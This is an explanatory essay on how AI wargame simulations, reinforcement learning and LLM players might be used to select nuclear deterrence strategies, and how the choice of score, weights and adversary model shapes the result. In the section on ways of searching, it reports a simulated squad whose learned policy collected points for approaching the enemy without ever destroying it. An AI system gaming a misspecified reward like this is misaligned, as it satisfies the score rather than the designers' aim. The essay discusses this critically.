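# AI wargame simulation and the choice of a nuclear deterrence strategy

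## Deterrence, wargames and the search for a best strategy

A nuclear deterrence strategy is a plan for persuading an adversary not to attack by making the expected harm from attacking too great. Governments have long tested such plans in wargames, exercises in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. AI wargame simulation gives some or all of those decisions to software, which can replay a crisis thousands of times while a search procedure looks for the strategy with the best score. Armed forces are still at an early stage of using these simulations. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre, in *From Strategy to Code* (2025), reported its first AI-enabled wargame experiment in November 2025.

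### Threats and belief

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them in return for a US promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

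Kennedy made two kinds of threat that week. Strategists still use the distinction between them that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Kennedy declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. This was deterrence, in which one side announces a consequence and waits, and if the threat works, nothing happens. The blockade was compellence, Schelling's word for using threats or force to make an adversary do something or stop something already begun. He thought compellence was harder. The side making the threat has to start something, keep it up until the adversary gives way, and set a deadline. It also has to make clear how much it wants, since "go back" doesn't specify how far, and convince the adversary that the pressure will stop after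 compliance. A coercive strategy, meaning a plan of threats, signals and limited force to change an adversary's choice, can use both deterrence and compellence.

Deterrence depends on credibility, which is how far an adversary believes that the other side will carry out a threat or promise. Strength alone does not create it. *Understanding Deterrence*, a survey chapter on American defence policy, separates deterrence by denial (convincing an attacker that the attack will fail) from deterrence by punishment (convincing him that he will suffer for it afterwards), and treats the local military balance as only one factor in success. Kennedy's threat of full retaliation for a single missile was one of punishment. It hardly fitted the policy of controlled and flexible response that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had set out less than six months earlier. Schelling did not know whether Kennedy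 meant the threat. He judged that carrying it out would have been irrational, but still found it "not entirely incredible".

To punish an attacker, a state also needs weapons that survive the first strike. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, for instance from submarines at sea. If one side lacks it, both have a reason to fire first, because the vulnerable side may lose its weapons by waiting and the other may hope to escape retaliation.

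Strategists often arrange the many possible moves between a diplomatic protest and a nuclear exchange on an escalation ladder, a list ordered from mildest to most destructive. Herman Kahn's 1965 ladder had 44 rungs. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reduced it to 30 options for a simulated nuclear crisis, from "Complete Surrender" through "Military Posturing" and "Limited Nuclear Use" to "Strategic Nuclear War". Kennedy's blockade would sit somewhere near military posturing, far below the retaliation he threatened.

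### Three kinds of wargame

In the oldest kind of wargame, people sit round a table and play governments or commanders, and an adjudicator (a person, a rule set or a model) decides the result of each move. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* counts only this kind as a wargame, because the human decisions are the point of the exercise. It uses the term simulation-assisted analysis when an automated system makes the decisions, though common usage is looser. A human game produces an account of moves and the reasons for them, from which analysts take ideas for further study. No two games turn out alike, and NATO Allied Command Transformation warns against using them alone to predict anything. Lincoln Bloomfield (1959) wrote in *Political Gaming*, a paper for the US Army War College, that victory is not a very meaningful concept in games of diplomacy and crisis, and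 that their value lies in appraisals of complicated and often unresolved situations.

Computer combat simulations produce numerical results. One such program, Command: Modern Operations, which the American services and the British defence ministry use, has a database of real ships, aircraft, sensors and weapons, and decides each engagement by weighted chance. An analyst can run the same battle many times to see how often each side wins, what it loses and how long the battle takes. The program tracks positions, ranges, ammunition and damage, but it has no natural way to represent what one leader believes about another's threat, so an analyst who wants to include that has to invent one.

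In the newest kind of wargame, large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, replace the human players. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that earlier automation mostly handled "quantitative" games, which have a fixed menu of moves and fixed consequences, whereas an LLM can also play or referee "qualitative" games, in which players may describe any move that would be possible in real life. Such games produce transcripts as well as results. Payne ran 21 of them and collected about 780,000 words of written reasoning. LLM games may also be cheaper. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts the price of a typical US government game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and argues that for the price of one traditional game an analyst could run several with LLM players and vary the starting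 scenario each time. That would help with a fault of human games, whose designers tend to write opening scenarios that lead to war, but it would not show that the LLM players behave like the leaders they represent.

### The six parts of a search

A designer has to supply six things to turn any of these into a search for the best strategy. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a British study by Chance, Pender and colleagues, shows all six in a compact example. It describes a program built to find the most damaging reply that an enemy ("Red") could make to a planned attack by friendly forces ("Blue"). In one scenario, Red defends a strip of coast with a frigate and six fighter jets against Blue's two groups of tanks and a frigate. The table compares this example with Payne's nuclear crisis.

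| Part | Chance and colleagues: coastal defence | Payne: nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Distance, relative position, identity and side of every other unit | Territory, strength of both forces, record of past signals and moves |
| Allowed actions | Move 2 km north, south, east or west, or attack | 30 options on an escalation ladder, plus a public signal that may be a bluff |
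| Adversary model | Blue follows one fixed plan | Another LLM plays the opposing leader |
| Adjudicator | Command: Modern Operations | Fixed formulas for territory, losses and accidents |
| Objective function | Points for moves, attacks and victory, with more for a faster victory | No formula given to the players; the analyst counts wins |
| Search method | Reinforcement learning | Repeated games and a tally |

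The adversary model determines how the other side in the simulation responds. It can be as simple as Blue's fixed plan or as ambitious as the one in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), where an AI system simulates a state's decision-making in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. For deterrence, this is the most important part of the simulation, because a deterrent threat is meant to change what the adversary chooses, and a Blue force that follows its plan whatever Red does cannot be deterred.

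The wargaming analyst Stephen Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how consistent AI judges are in that role. He took 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise, held the die rolls fixed, and had the same AI judges rule on the same actions again. Between 3 and 6 per cent of the outcomes changed between success and failure when a judge could only adjust a difficulty taken from a rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when it set the difficulty itself. The test measured only consistency, so even the more consistent judges may have been consistently wrong. But when a judge sets the difficulty itself, any difference a search finds between two nearly equal strategies may be little more than noise.

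### One cycle of the loop

In the coastal scenario, the program starts with a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. At first, these probabilities are close to arbitrary. The simulator moves Blue's tanks and frigate along their planned routes, resolves any attacks and returns the new positions. The program then uses the policy to choose Red's next actions based on those positions. This repeats until Blue takes the coast or Red has held it. If Red does nothing, Blue takes the coast within an hour of simulated time.

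Red then receives a score. It earns 0.5 points for each move and 5 for each attack, and loses 10 for straying too far from the area. A win earns 100 points plus 10,800 minus the number of time steps used. A victory after 4,000 steps brings 6,900 points and one after 8,000 steps only 2,900, so the speed of a victory affects the score far more than the 100 points for winning. The formula does not include Red's own losses. The search method raises the probability of actions that led to better scores than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, and the next game begins with the altered policy.

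After 10.8 million time steps of training, Red won 85 per cent of its games. In a second scenario, in which Red's aircraft had to stop an armoured advance on two bridges, the trained program won 91 per cent of games, compared with 27 per cent for a human user's plan. The gap is large, but it comes from a single human plan and a simulator of only moderate detail. Chance and colleagues add that a real commander might find the program's risks unacceptable.

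A planner could in principle run the Cuban missile crisis through the same cycle. The candidate strategy might be a blockade with a one-week deadline. The adversary model would generate Khrushchev's reply, the adjudicator would determine whether a Soviet ship turned back or a shot was fired, and the objective function would give the outcome a numerical score. The search would then test an air strike, or a blockade without a deadline.

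### Ways of searching

The simplest method is to list the candidate plans, play each against the enemy's possible replies, and keep the one with the highest score. Military staffs do a version of this by hand when they compare courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. They talk through each plan as action, reaction and counteraction, and as *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* points out, the labour limits them to a very small number. Software can compare many more, but the winner still depends on how thoroughly the enemy searches for a reply. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, tested this on 50 invented scenarios, scoring each plan as 0.5 times its effectiveness, minus 0.3 times its cost, minus 0.2 times its risk. The same plans for Blue, the friendly side, won 92 per cent of the time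 in a simple battle check when Red, the enemy, had one random reply, and 82 per cent when Red could draw eight replies and use the best. The benchmark is small and wholly synthetic, so the size of the drop means little for real planning, but one would expect plans to do worse anywhere when the enemy can choose from more replies.

Comparing every possible course of action soon becomes impossible. With 30 options a turn, one side has about 590 trillion sequences of moves over ten turns, not counting the adversary's replies.

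Reinforcement learning avoids the full list by learning from the games it plays. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, a paper from West Point on a planning aid for small army units, gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

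G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only the reward tells the program what the designer wants, and Corbett's own trial shows how that can go wrong. A simulated squad had to destroy an enemy squad, for 5 points, with 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. After nearly four hours of training the scores had levelled off, and the squad had never destroyed the enemy. Corbett blames a search that settled too early on locally good paths. The reward table suggests what those paths were. One version averaged 8.2 points a game without a single kill, and the only positive entry left to explain such a score is the one for getting closer.

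Reinforcement learning also needs an opponent, which self-play supplies by having the program play copies of itself. Researchers have recently used self-play for *Generals.io*, an online strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. The program in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) first imitated expert players and then improved by playing against a changing pool of its own earlier versions. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) left out the human examples, and its program held the top of the public ranking over two months and beat the strongest human players. A copy is an excellent opponent in a game with fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but a doubtful one in a nuclear crisis. Unless the designers write a separate score for the other side, a simulated Khrushchev will have either the same goals as Kennedy or exactly opposite ones.

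Repeated LLM games involve no such training. The analyst runs the same crisis with different models, instructions or opening moves, counts the results, and treats the approach that did best as the stronger one. Unlike comparison by software and reinforcement learning, LLM games can start without an explicit score, but their rules usually introduce one. In Payne's simulation, the side that chooses the higher rung generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ends the game. The players never see the numbers assigned to the rungs, but ranking players by games won partly ranks them by their readiness to escalate. The briefing can also favour escalation. In one scenario, the briefing given to both leaders states that the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate", which assumes away the second-strike capability on which nuclear deterrence normally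 rests.

### What the loop selects

When such a loop selects a deterrence strategy, that strategy has scored higher than the others the search tried, against a particular adversary model, under a particular adjudicator, on a formula that usually combines deterrence, control, low casualties and speed. But a government in a crisis needs to know what a particular adversary will believe and do. In 1962 that depended on how Khrushchev read a threat that even Schelling could not confidently call a bluff. The RAND Corporation, the American research institute that pioneered realistic political games, tried early on to give political factors and strategies numerical values but gave up. By Bloomfield's account, its researchers concluded that formal payoffs would oversimplify the world and confuse the assessment of strategies. A machine search needs such numbers, whether a designer specifies them or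 they are implied by the rules. This leaves open how far the highest-scoring strategy can count as a decision about what a nuclear power should threaten and be ready to do.

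## Turning deterrence, control, low casualties and speed into a score

An objective function can only add up things that a simulator records, such as units destroyed, days elapsed or moves made. Casualties and speed are fairly close to such quantities, but control is vaguer, and successful deterrence leaves nothing to record. The designer therefore picks a measurable quantity, or proxy, to stand in for each aim, and the search maximises the proxy.

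The choice of what to reward can change the kind of strategy a program learns. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, a program that got no credit for material advantage soon settled into gathering troops and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The designers then rewarded it for holding more land, troops and castles than its opponent. It took fewer unnecessary risks and won 71.9 per cent of its games against a version without that reward.

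### Deterrence

*Dancing in the Dark* (Sweijs and Bertolini, 2023), a report from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), compares measuring deterrence to Sherlock Holmes's problem of the dog that did not bark. When an adversary does not attack, the threat may have stopped him, or he may have lacked the intention or the means, or held back for an unrelated reason. Nuclear deterrence can be measured only when it fails. NSI, a research firm, contrasts it with cyber deterrence, where hostile acts recur so often that analysts should be able to see whether a policy moderates them.

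Analysts with so little evidence tend to use whatever is easiest to get. In one well-known academic dataset, troop movements counted as a key sign that a state meant to attack, although states also move troops to defend themselves. Even when the facts are clear, whether deterrence worked depends on what the threat was supposed to prevent. Sweijs and Bertolini point out that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO deterrence failed if its aim was to stop Russia using force in territorial disputes, but succeeded if its aim was to keep the war inside Ukraine.

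A simulation lets the analyst remove the threat and run the same crisis again, which historians cannot do with the Cuban Missile Crisis. If the simulated adversary attacks in 12 of 100 runs without the threat and in 4 of 100 with it, the threat has prevented 8 attacks. But that result depends on the adversary model, and a designer who made the simulated adversary strongly averse to punishment largely determined the result in advance.

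Simpler proxies avoid the second set of runs. A designer can award points when the adversary withdraws, but that measures compellence, since the adversary must already have started something. A strategy that let a crisis begin and then forced a retreat would outscore one under which the adversary never moved. A designer can also score the damage that the strategy threatens, but that rewards large arsenals and drastic threats whether or not they are credible, so Kennedy's threat of full retaliation would score far higher than his blockade.

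### Assured destruction

In the 1960s, the United States sized its nuclear forces by the damage they threatened to inflict. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) traces how this came about. McNamara had first wanted to aim American weapons at Soviet forces and spare cities, at least at the start of a war. After he set out this idea in a June 1962 speech, the Strategic Air Command asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara kept asking his aide William Kaufmann what the upper limit was.

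The ceiling McNamara adopted was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise attack on American forces. He told President Johnson in December 1964, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, that nobody could say precisely how much destruction that would take. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing 25 per cent of the population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would be enough. The standard later fell to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

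The *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian gives the calculations of the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. One hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. Beyond that, extra warheads added little for their cost. Two hundred delivered warheads met the later standard but not the 1964 one, which required killing a quarter of the population.

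The percentages fall roughly at the point where more warheads would have added little destruction. That is a sensible place to stop buying warheads, but it is very weak evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. Two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, called the standard a "judgment" by McNamara that the President, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Kaufmann was blunter, telling an interviewer in 1996 that assured destruction was a "white lie" and a device "to try to fend off the Air Force".

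The standard seems to have worked as a limit on purchases. A couple of years later, McNamara was recommending a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. But the standard did not describe how the United States would fight. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities", though he accepted that strikes on military targets might have had much the same result. McNamara also built in a margin of caution, arguing in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that planners had to assume the worst plausible case about an enemy's forces and intentions.

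Critics disputed the assumption that everyone would find the same losses intolerable. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, a study for the Pentagon, called deterrence a psychological phenomenon and collected very different American guesses about how Soviet leaders thought. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought any real political leader would regard one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary, thought Soviet leaders might accept heavy casualties if the United States ceased to exist and their own country could recover. Bundy's view would imply that McNamara's threshold was far too high, while Brown's would imply that it measured the wrong thing, because deterrence depended on how the two sides would compare after the war.

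The proxy could also fail if the Soviets evacuated their cities. A Soviet civil defence manual held that early evacuation could cut deaths in a large city from as much as 90 per cent of its people to between 5 and 8 per cent. Boylan and colleagues treated this as a serious weakness in American policy. By the population standard, a successful evacuation would have removed much of the deterrent, even though Soviet factories and housing would have been as exposed as before.

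There was also a moral objection. Donald Brennan, who added the word "mutual" in 1969 to produce the acronym MAD, argued against any permanent system that would kill millions of civilians by design if it failed. The standard counted their deaths as a measure of success. If a search rewards both deterrence through threatened damage and low casualties, harm to the same Soviet civilians can both raise and lower a strategy's score.

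Later governments moved away from the formula, at least in their declared policy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) quotes Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, as denying that US strategy targeted the population and saying that it threatened what Soviet leaders valued instead. But the habit of equating deterrence with destruction has lasted. The strategist Keith Payne (2009), a different person from the Kenneth Payne of the simulated crises, found it behind the argument that nuclear weapons now add little to deterrence because other weapons can destroy the same targets. A score that counts only targets leads to the same conclusion.

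### Control

In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara*, Lemnitzer (1961) wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted nuclear war plans that gave them more control over the response, caused less destruction unrelated to its objectives, and left them enough power after the first exchange to impose their will. A wargame designer could measure these goals by the highest rung reached on the escalation ladder, the number of unintended strikes, and the share of forces still in reserve. Scoring reserves rewards holding weapons back. If the score compares the two sides' remaining forces, it also rewards destroying the enemy's weapons early.

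The rungs of an escalation ladder have no natural spacing, so a designer has to invent one. Payne's ladder assigns 125 to an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, 175 to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, 950 to a final nuclear warning and 1,000 to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. If a designer used those values as a penalty for losing control, the step from a final warning to the destruction of cities would add 50 points to the penalty, the same as the step from 125 to 175, and a search using that penalty would not treat it as the worst step on the ladder. A penalty on high rungs also gives surrender an excellent score, since surrender is at the bottom.

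Much of what planners mean by control depends on the adversary. In the 1964 memorandum, McNamara judged that American missiles would do most to limit damage if the Soviet Union delayed attacking US cities for an hour or more, while bombers needed a delay of eight hours. No American plan could guarantee either delay. Control can also work against deterrence. Some threats, including what Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance, frighten an adversary because neither side fully controls what happens next.

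### Casualties

The usual proxy for low casualties is expected deaths, the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A 0.2 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million people comes to 200,000 expected deaths, the same as a conventional war certain to kill 200,000. Most people would not regard these as equivalent, because the first will probably kill no one but could destroy a country. A designer who cares about the difference has to add a second term to the score, such as the average number of deaths in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

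A rare war may also fail to appear in the simulation. If the risk of war is 0.2 per cent per run, there is a 37 per cent chance that 500 runs will contain no war, and the search will then record the strategy as harmless.

Whoever designs the score must also decide whose deaths to count. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) estimated that a war that began with a surprise Soviet strike on cities and military targets would kill 75 million people in the United States, 115 million in Western Europe and 65 million in the Soviet Union. A score that counted only American deaths would include less than a third of that total and leave out the largest group, the Western Europeans, who were mostly citizens of allied countries.

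Counting only one's own dead can also make a first strike attractive. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the 1968 budget, estimated that a Soviet attack on cities and military targets in 1971 would kill 30 to 45 per cent of Americans, and that 28 per cent would die if the United States struck first. In a simulation whose adversary always attacks, the search would therefore select a first strike. If an attack is only possible, striking first makes the 28 per cent loss certain, so waiting leads to fewer expected American deaths unless the chance of attack exceeds 62 per cent on the higher estimate, or 93 per cent on the lower. The adversary model supplies that probability, so it can determine the recommendation.

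Low casualties and deterrence sometimes call for opposite policies. In 1968 McNamara estimated that missile defences and shelters could reduce American deaths in some possible wars from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. That would greatly improve a casualty score, but supporters of assured destruction still opposed large defences because they expected the Soviet Union to add missiles to restore its own deterrent. Boylan and colleagues doubted that it would. The value of the defences depends on how the Soviet Union would have responded, which can't be determined from a casualty count.

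### Speed

Speed looks like the easiest aim to measure, since the designer can subtract points for each day until the crisis ends. A bias towards speed can also enter the score unnoticed. Corbett describes small penalties for every step of a mission, though the published table of rewards has no general penalty for time. The search's discount factor of 0.99 still made faster rewards worth more. In games that could last 5,000 decisions, a reward that arrived 100 decisions later counted for 37 per cent of its value, and one that arrived 500 decisions later for less than 1 per cent.

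A score of this kind favors ultimatums, which combine a demand and a deadline with a threat of force. HCSS's *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, an introduction to a book by Tim Sweijs, reports on 87 of them between 1920 and 2020. The other side complied with almost half. Even where the crisis escalated, the state that issued the ultimatum usually got what it demanded. So a search that favors ultimatums may be estimating their chances correctly. But HCSS calls ultimatums "dangerous bargaining moves". Governments presumably issue them when they expect to win, and of the episodes HCSS names, only the Berlin crises set nuclear powers against each other.

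A penalty for each day also favours early strikes, because an attack ends the waiting. It gives no credit for using the time to negotiate, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in the six days it took them to reach their bargain. Delay does increase the risk of an accident, since forces on alert for two months have more chances of one than forces on alert for ten days. But the estimated probability of war should include that risk, and if it does, a daily penalty counts it twice.

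### Two strategies and one formula

An invented example shows how the terms combine. A planner compares a patient strategy with an ultimatum, using

Score = 100 × P(favourable outcome) − a × days − b × (expected deaths ÷ 100,000)

where a and b are weights that the planner chooses. A war kills 100 million people.

| | Patience | Ultimatum |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable outcome | 55% | 75% |
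| Length of the crisis | 60 days | 10 days |
| Chance of war | 0.2% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Score with a = 0.5, b = 1 | 55 − 30 − 2 = 23 | 75 − 5 − 10 = 60 |
| Score with a = 0, b = 3 | 55 − 0 − 6 = 49 | 75 − 0 − 30 = 45 |

With the first weights, the ultimatum wins by 37 points, 25 of which come from the time penalty. With the second, patience wins by 4, even though the adversary and the crisis are the same.

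The weights determine how many expected deaths a gain in speed or success can offset in the score. At a = 0.5 and b = 1, ending the crisis one day sooner offsets 50,000 expected deaths, and turning certain failure into certain success offsets 10 million. An official who would never sign a paper stating these trade-offs might well approve the formula. At b = 3, the same change from failure to success offsets about 3.3 million deaths.

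If the score doesn't penalize time, the strategies tie at b = 2.5. The search selects the ultimatum at 2.4 and patience at 2.6, so a small change in b produces a large change in policy. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), a paper on choosing between policies with several aims, warns of such jumps. It reports that designers often set weights in advance and then adjust them by trial and error. In a nuclear crisis, they would presumably adjust the weights until the output looked right, which would make the output poor evidence that the selected strategy is the better one.

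The probabilities matter as much as the weights. With the first pair of weights, patience scores higher than the ultimatum once the ultimatum's risk of war exceeds 4.7 per cent. Without the penalty for time, that threshold falls to 2.2 per cent. The 1 per cent risk used here is below both thresholds, but it came from a simulator, and there have been too few nuclear crises involving ultimatums to check it.

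### Putting off the weights

A planner can avoid choosing weights at the start by keeping the aims separate. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), which balances safety, time and energy for large lorries, uses the standard test, in which one option dominates another if it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto front, where improving on one aim means doing worse on another.

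Patience and the ultimatum are both on the front. A clumsier ultimatum, with a 70 per cent chance of success in 10 days and a 2 per cent risk of war, is excluded because the original does better on two counts and equally well on the third. Planners can reject it without putting a value on a life, but the front gives them no way to choose between patience and the original ultimatum.

It can also show options that a weighted score would never rank first. Suppose a third strategy, gradual pressure, has a 62 per cent chance of success, takes 35 days and carries a 0.6 per cent risk of war. It is on the front because it succeeds more often than patience and is safer than the ultimatum. Whatever the values of a and b, it scores exactly 3 points below the average of the other two, so at least one of them always scores higher. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement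 learning* (2026) states the general rule that weighted sums miss any part of the front that curves inwards.

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that weights can reach every point on the front, because the set of achievable results has no inward curves. Both views can be right, depending on whether the program may randomise. Tossing a coin between patience and the ultimatum gives, on average, a 65 per cent chance of success in 35 days at a 0.6 per cent risk of war. That dominates gradual pressure, which therefore drops off the front. A program can randomise like this over thousands of games, but a cabinet facing a single crisis would have trouble defending a choice made by coin toss.

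The other way to avoid weights is to set a hard constraint, a limit that no gain on another aim can offset. With a ceiling of 0.7 per cent on the risk of war, the ultimatum is ruled out, and gradual pressure beats patience on both remaining aims. At 0.5 per cent only patience is allowed, and at 1 per cent the ultimatum is allowed again. The planner no longer has to decide how heavily to weigh a death against other aims, but the choice of strategy now depends on where the ceiling is set.

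*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits on simulated air strikes. Crewed aircraft had to survive, keep a reserve of fuel and stay out of closed airspace, and the planning program could always stand down. The program without constraints earned the highest reward but broke a limit in 44 per cent of its test missions, against a target of 5 per cent. Another program had to keep its average violation rate low across five scenarios. It could do so and still break the limits at almost four times the target rate in one of them. Only the researchers' own method, designed to hold the limit in each scenario, had estimated violation rates within 5 per cent in all five, and its reward matched that of the best constrained rival.

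In nuclear planning, it matters whether a limit on the risk of war applies to the average across crises or to each crisis. A strategy could average a 0.5 per cent risk across ten simulated crises by having no risk in nine and a 5 per cent risk in the tenth. If the real crisis resembled the tenth, the risk would be about ten times the average.

Strict limits take many trials to check. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is no higher than 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 0.2 per cent takes about 1,500 simulated crises without a war, and even then the result holds only for the simulator. Their planners could also avoid breaking any limit by keeping the aircraft on the ground. A government in a nuclear crisis has no equivalent option, because waiting has its own risk of war,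 and a low enough ceiling would rule out every option.

Somebody still has to choose the point on the front, set the ceiling and decide whether the ceiling applies on average or every time. McNamara, whose staff were as committed to calculation as any in government, made the same point in the 1964 memorandum. He wrote that analysis could focus the issue of how far to insure against uncertainty, but "no mechanical rule can substitute for such judgment".

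### What usually has no term

A formula gives zero weight to any consequence it leaves out. Corbett's squad trained in a mock village, but its table of rewards had no entry for civilians. A formula for a nuclear crisis leaves out more consequences than a formula for a squad does.

| Consequence | What a designer could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Deaths and damage in allied countries | Whether allies still trust the guarantee |
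| Third countries | Deaths from fallout, lost trade | Their claim to a say in the risk |
| Climate effects | Harvests lost to smoke from burning cities | A firm estimate, since the amount of smoke depends on targets and weather |
| Precedent of nuclear use | A fixed penalty for any use | The effect on later crises |
| Proliferation | The chance that another state starts a weapons programme | A way of tracing that choice to one crisis |
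| Legality | A ban on certain targets or orders | A ruling on disputed cases |
| Domestic consent | Polls or a vote in the legislature | Consent to dangers the public does not know about |
| Relations after the crisis | The chance of another crisis within ten years | Resentment, and its effect on future bargaining |

Allied and third-country deaths would be the easiest to add to the score, because the Pentagon was already estimating deaths in Western Europe in 1962. Climate effects are harder to add but still physical, so a model can at least give a range. Legality fits better as a constraint than as a term in the score, because if an unlawful order only loses points, it will still score highest whenever the gain is large enough.

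The rest mostly depend on what people would believe, so any numbers assigned to them soon become guesses. Boylan and colleagues argued that relying on assured destruction alone would weaken American promises to Western Europe, because allies would doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to protect theirs. They also thought this strategy would do little to discourage new nuclear powers, who could claim parity once they had perhaps two submarines' worth of missiles. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a designer a defensible figure. The precedent set by nuclear use is even harder to score, because the only wartime cases, in August 1945, involved a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

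Scores also tend to miss how a crisis affects later relations, because most simulations stop when the crisis does. A score for the Cuban missile crisis that stopped at 28 October 1962 would record a fast American success with almost no deaths. The political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski, whom Boylan and colleagues quote, suspected that the crisis had shown Soviet leaders how intolerable their military inferiority was. If he was right, the crisis contributed to a larger Soviet arsenal years later, which that score would leave out.

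## What game theory and statistics say about the best-scoring strategy

Even a formula that everyone accepted would rank strategies only against the simulator's model of the adversary. Game theorists call the top-ranked strategy a best reply, meaning that it does best against one particular opposing strategy. An equilibrium also requires the opposing strategy to be a best reply, so that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. A search can easily find a best reply to an adversary who is making a mistake, and a real adversary may stop making it.

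### Best replies and equilibria

In an example crisis, two states each choose to stand firm or yield. If one stands firm and the other yields, the first gains 10 and the second loses 10. If both yield, nothing changes. If both stand firm, they go to war and lose 100 each.

Suppose the adversary model yields 95 per cent of the time. Standing firm then earns 4.5 points on average and yielding loses 0.5, so the search picks standing firm. If the model yields only 85 per cent of the time, standing firm loses 6.5 points on average and yielding loses 1.5, so the search picks yielding. Evidence about a real government could hardly be good enough to tell whether it would yield 95 per cent of the time or 85.

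This game has three equilibria. In one, the first state stands firm and the second yields, and in another the roles are reversed. In the third, each state stands firm with a probability of 10 per cent, so 1 per cent of crises end in war. Which equilibrium two governments reach depends on what each expects of the other, not on the payoffs alone. Self-play may settle on any of the three, and an equilibrium strategy protects its user only if the adversary is playing the same equilibrium. If each state follows the equilibrium in which the other yields, both will stand firm and go to war.

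The problem gets worse if both governments use similar systems. Suppose each system, drawing on past behaviour, predicts that the adversary will yield 95 per cent of the time. Both systems recommend standing firm, both governments follow the advice, and a war that each system gave a 5 per cent probability becomes certain. This happens even though both systems calculated correctly, because each found the best reply to a government that was not yet using such a system.

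Fear can compound in a similar way. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could be trapped by a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of the other's fear raises the chance of an attack. In a simple version, the result can be very sensitive to how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent probability of attacking, and adds half of the probability it assigns to an attack by the other. Both end up at 10 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths, both end up at 50 per cent.

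Keeping a strategy secret would only partly prevent an adversary from adapting to it. A deterrent threat works only if the adversary knows about it, and he may also infer the strategy from past crises. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, opponents escalated against one model because they had come to expect restraint from it.

### An empty threat and an uncontrolled risk

A game with similar payoffs shows why a nuclear threat is hard to make credible. A challenger decides whether to demand a concession from a defender who has threatened war. If he does, the defender either concedes or fights. With no demand, both get 0. If the defender concedes, the challenger gains 10 and the defender loses 10. If they fight, each loses 100. Once challenged, the defender therefore does better by conceding, which gives the challenger reason to doubt the threat.

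Backward induction solves a game like this by starting from the last move. Once challenged, the defender loses 10 if he concedes and 100 if he carries out his threat, so he concedes. The challenger can work this out beforehand, so he doesn't believe the threat and makes the demand, however many warheads the defender has.

Now suppose that any challenge carries a chance p of a war that neither government chooses, perhaps because an officer misreads a radar screen or a local commander panics. If no war breaks out, the defender concedes as before. The challenger's expected result is

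10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is negative once p exceeds 10/110 (about 9.1 per cent). A 10 per cent risk of war therefore deters a challenger who was not deterred by the threat of certain war, because it works even if he doubts that the defender would deliberately choose a ruinous war.

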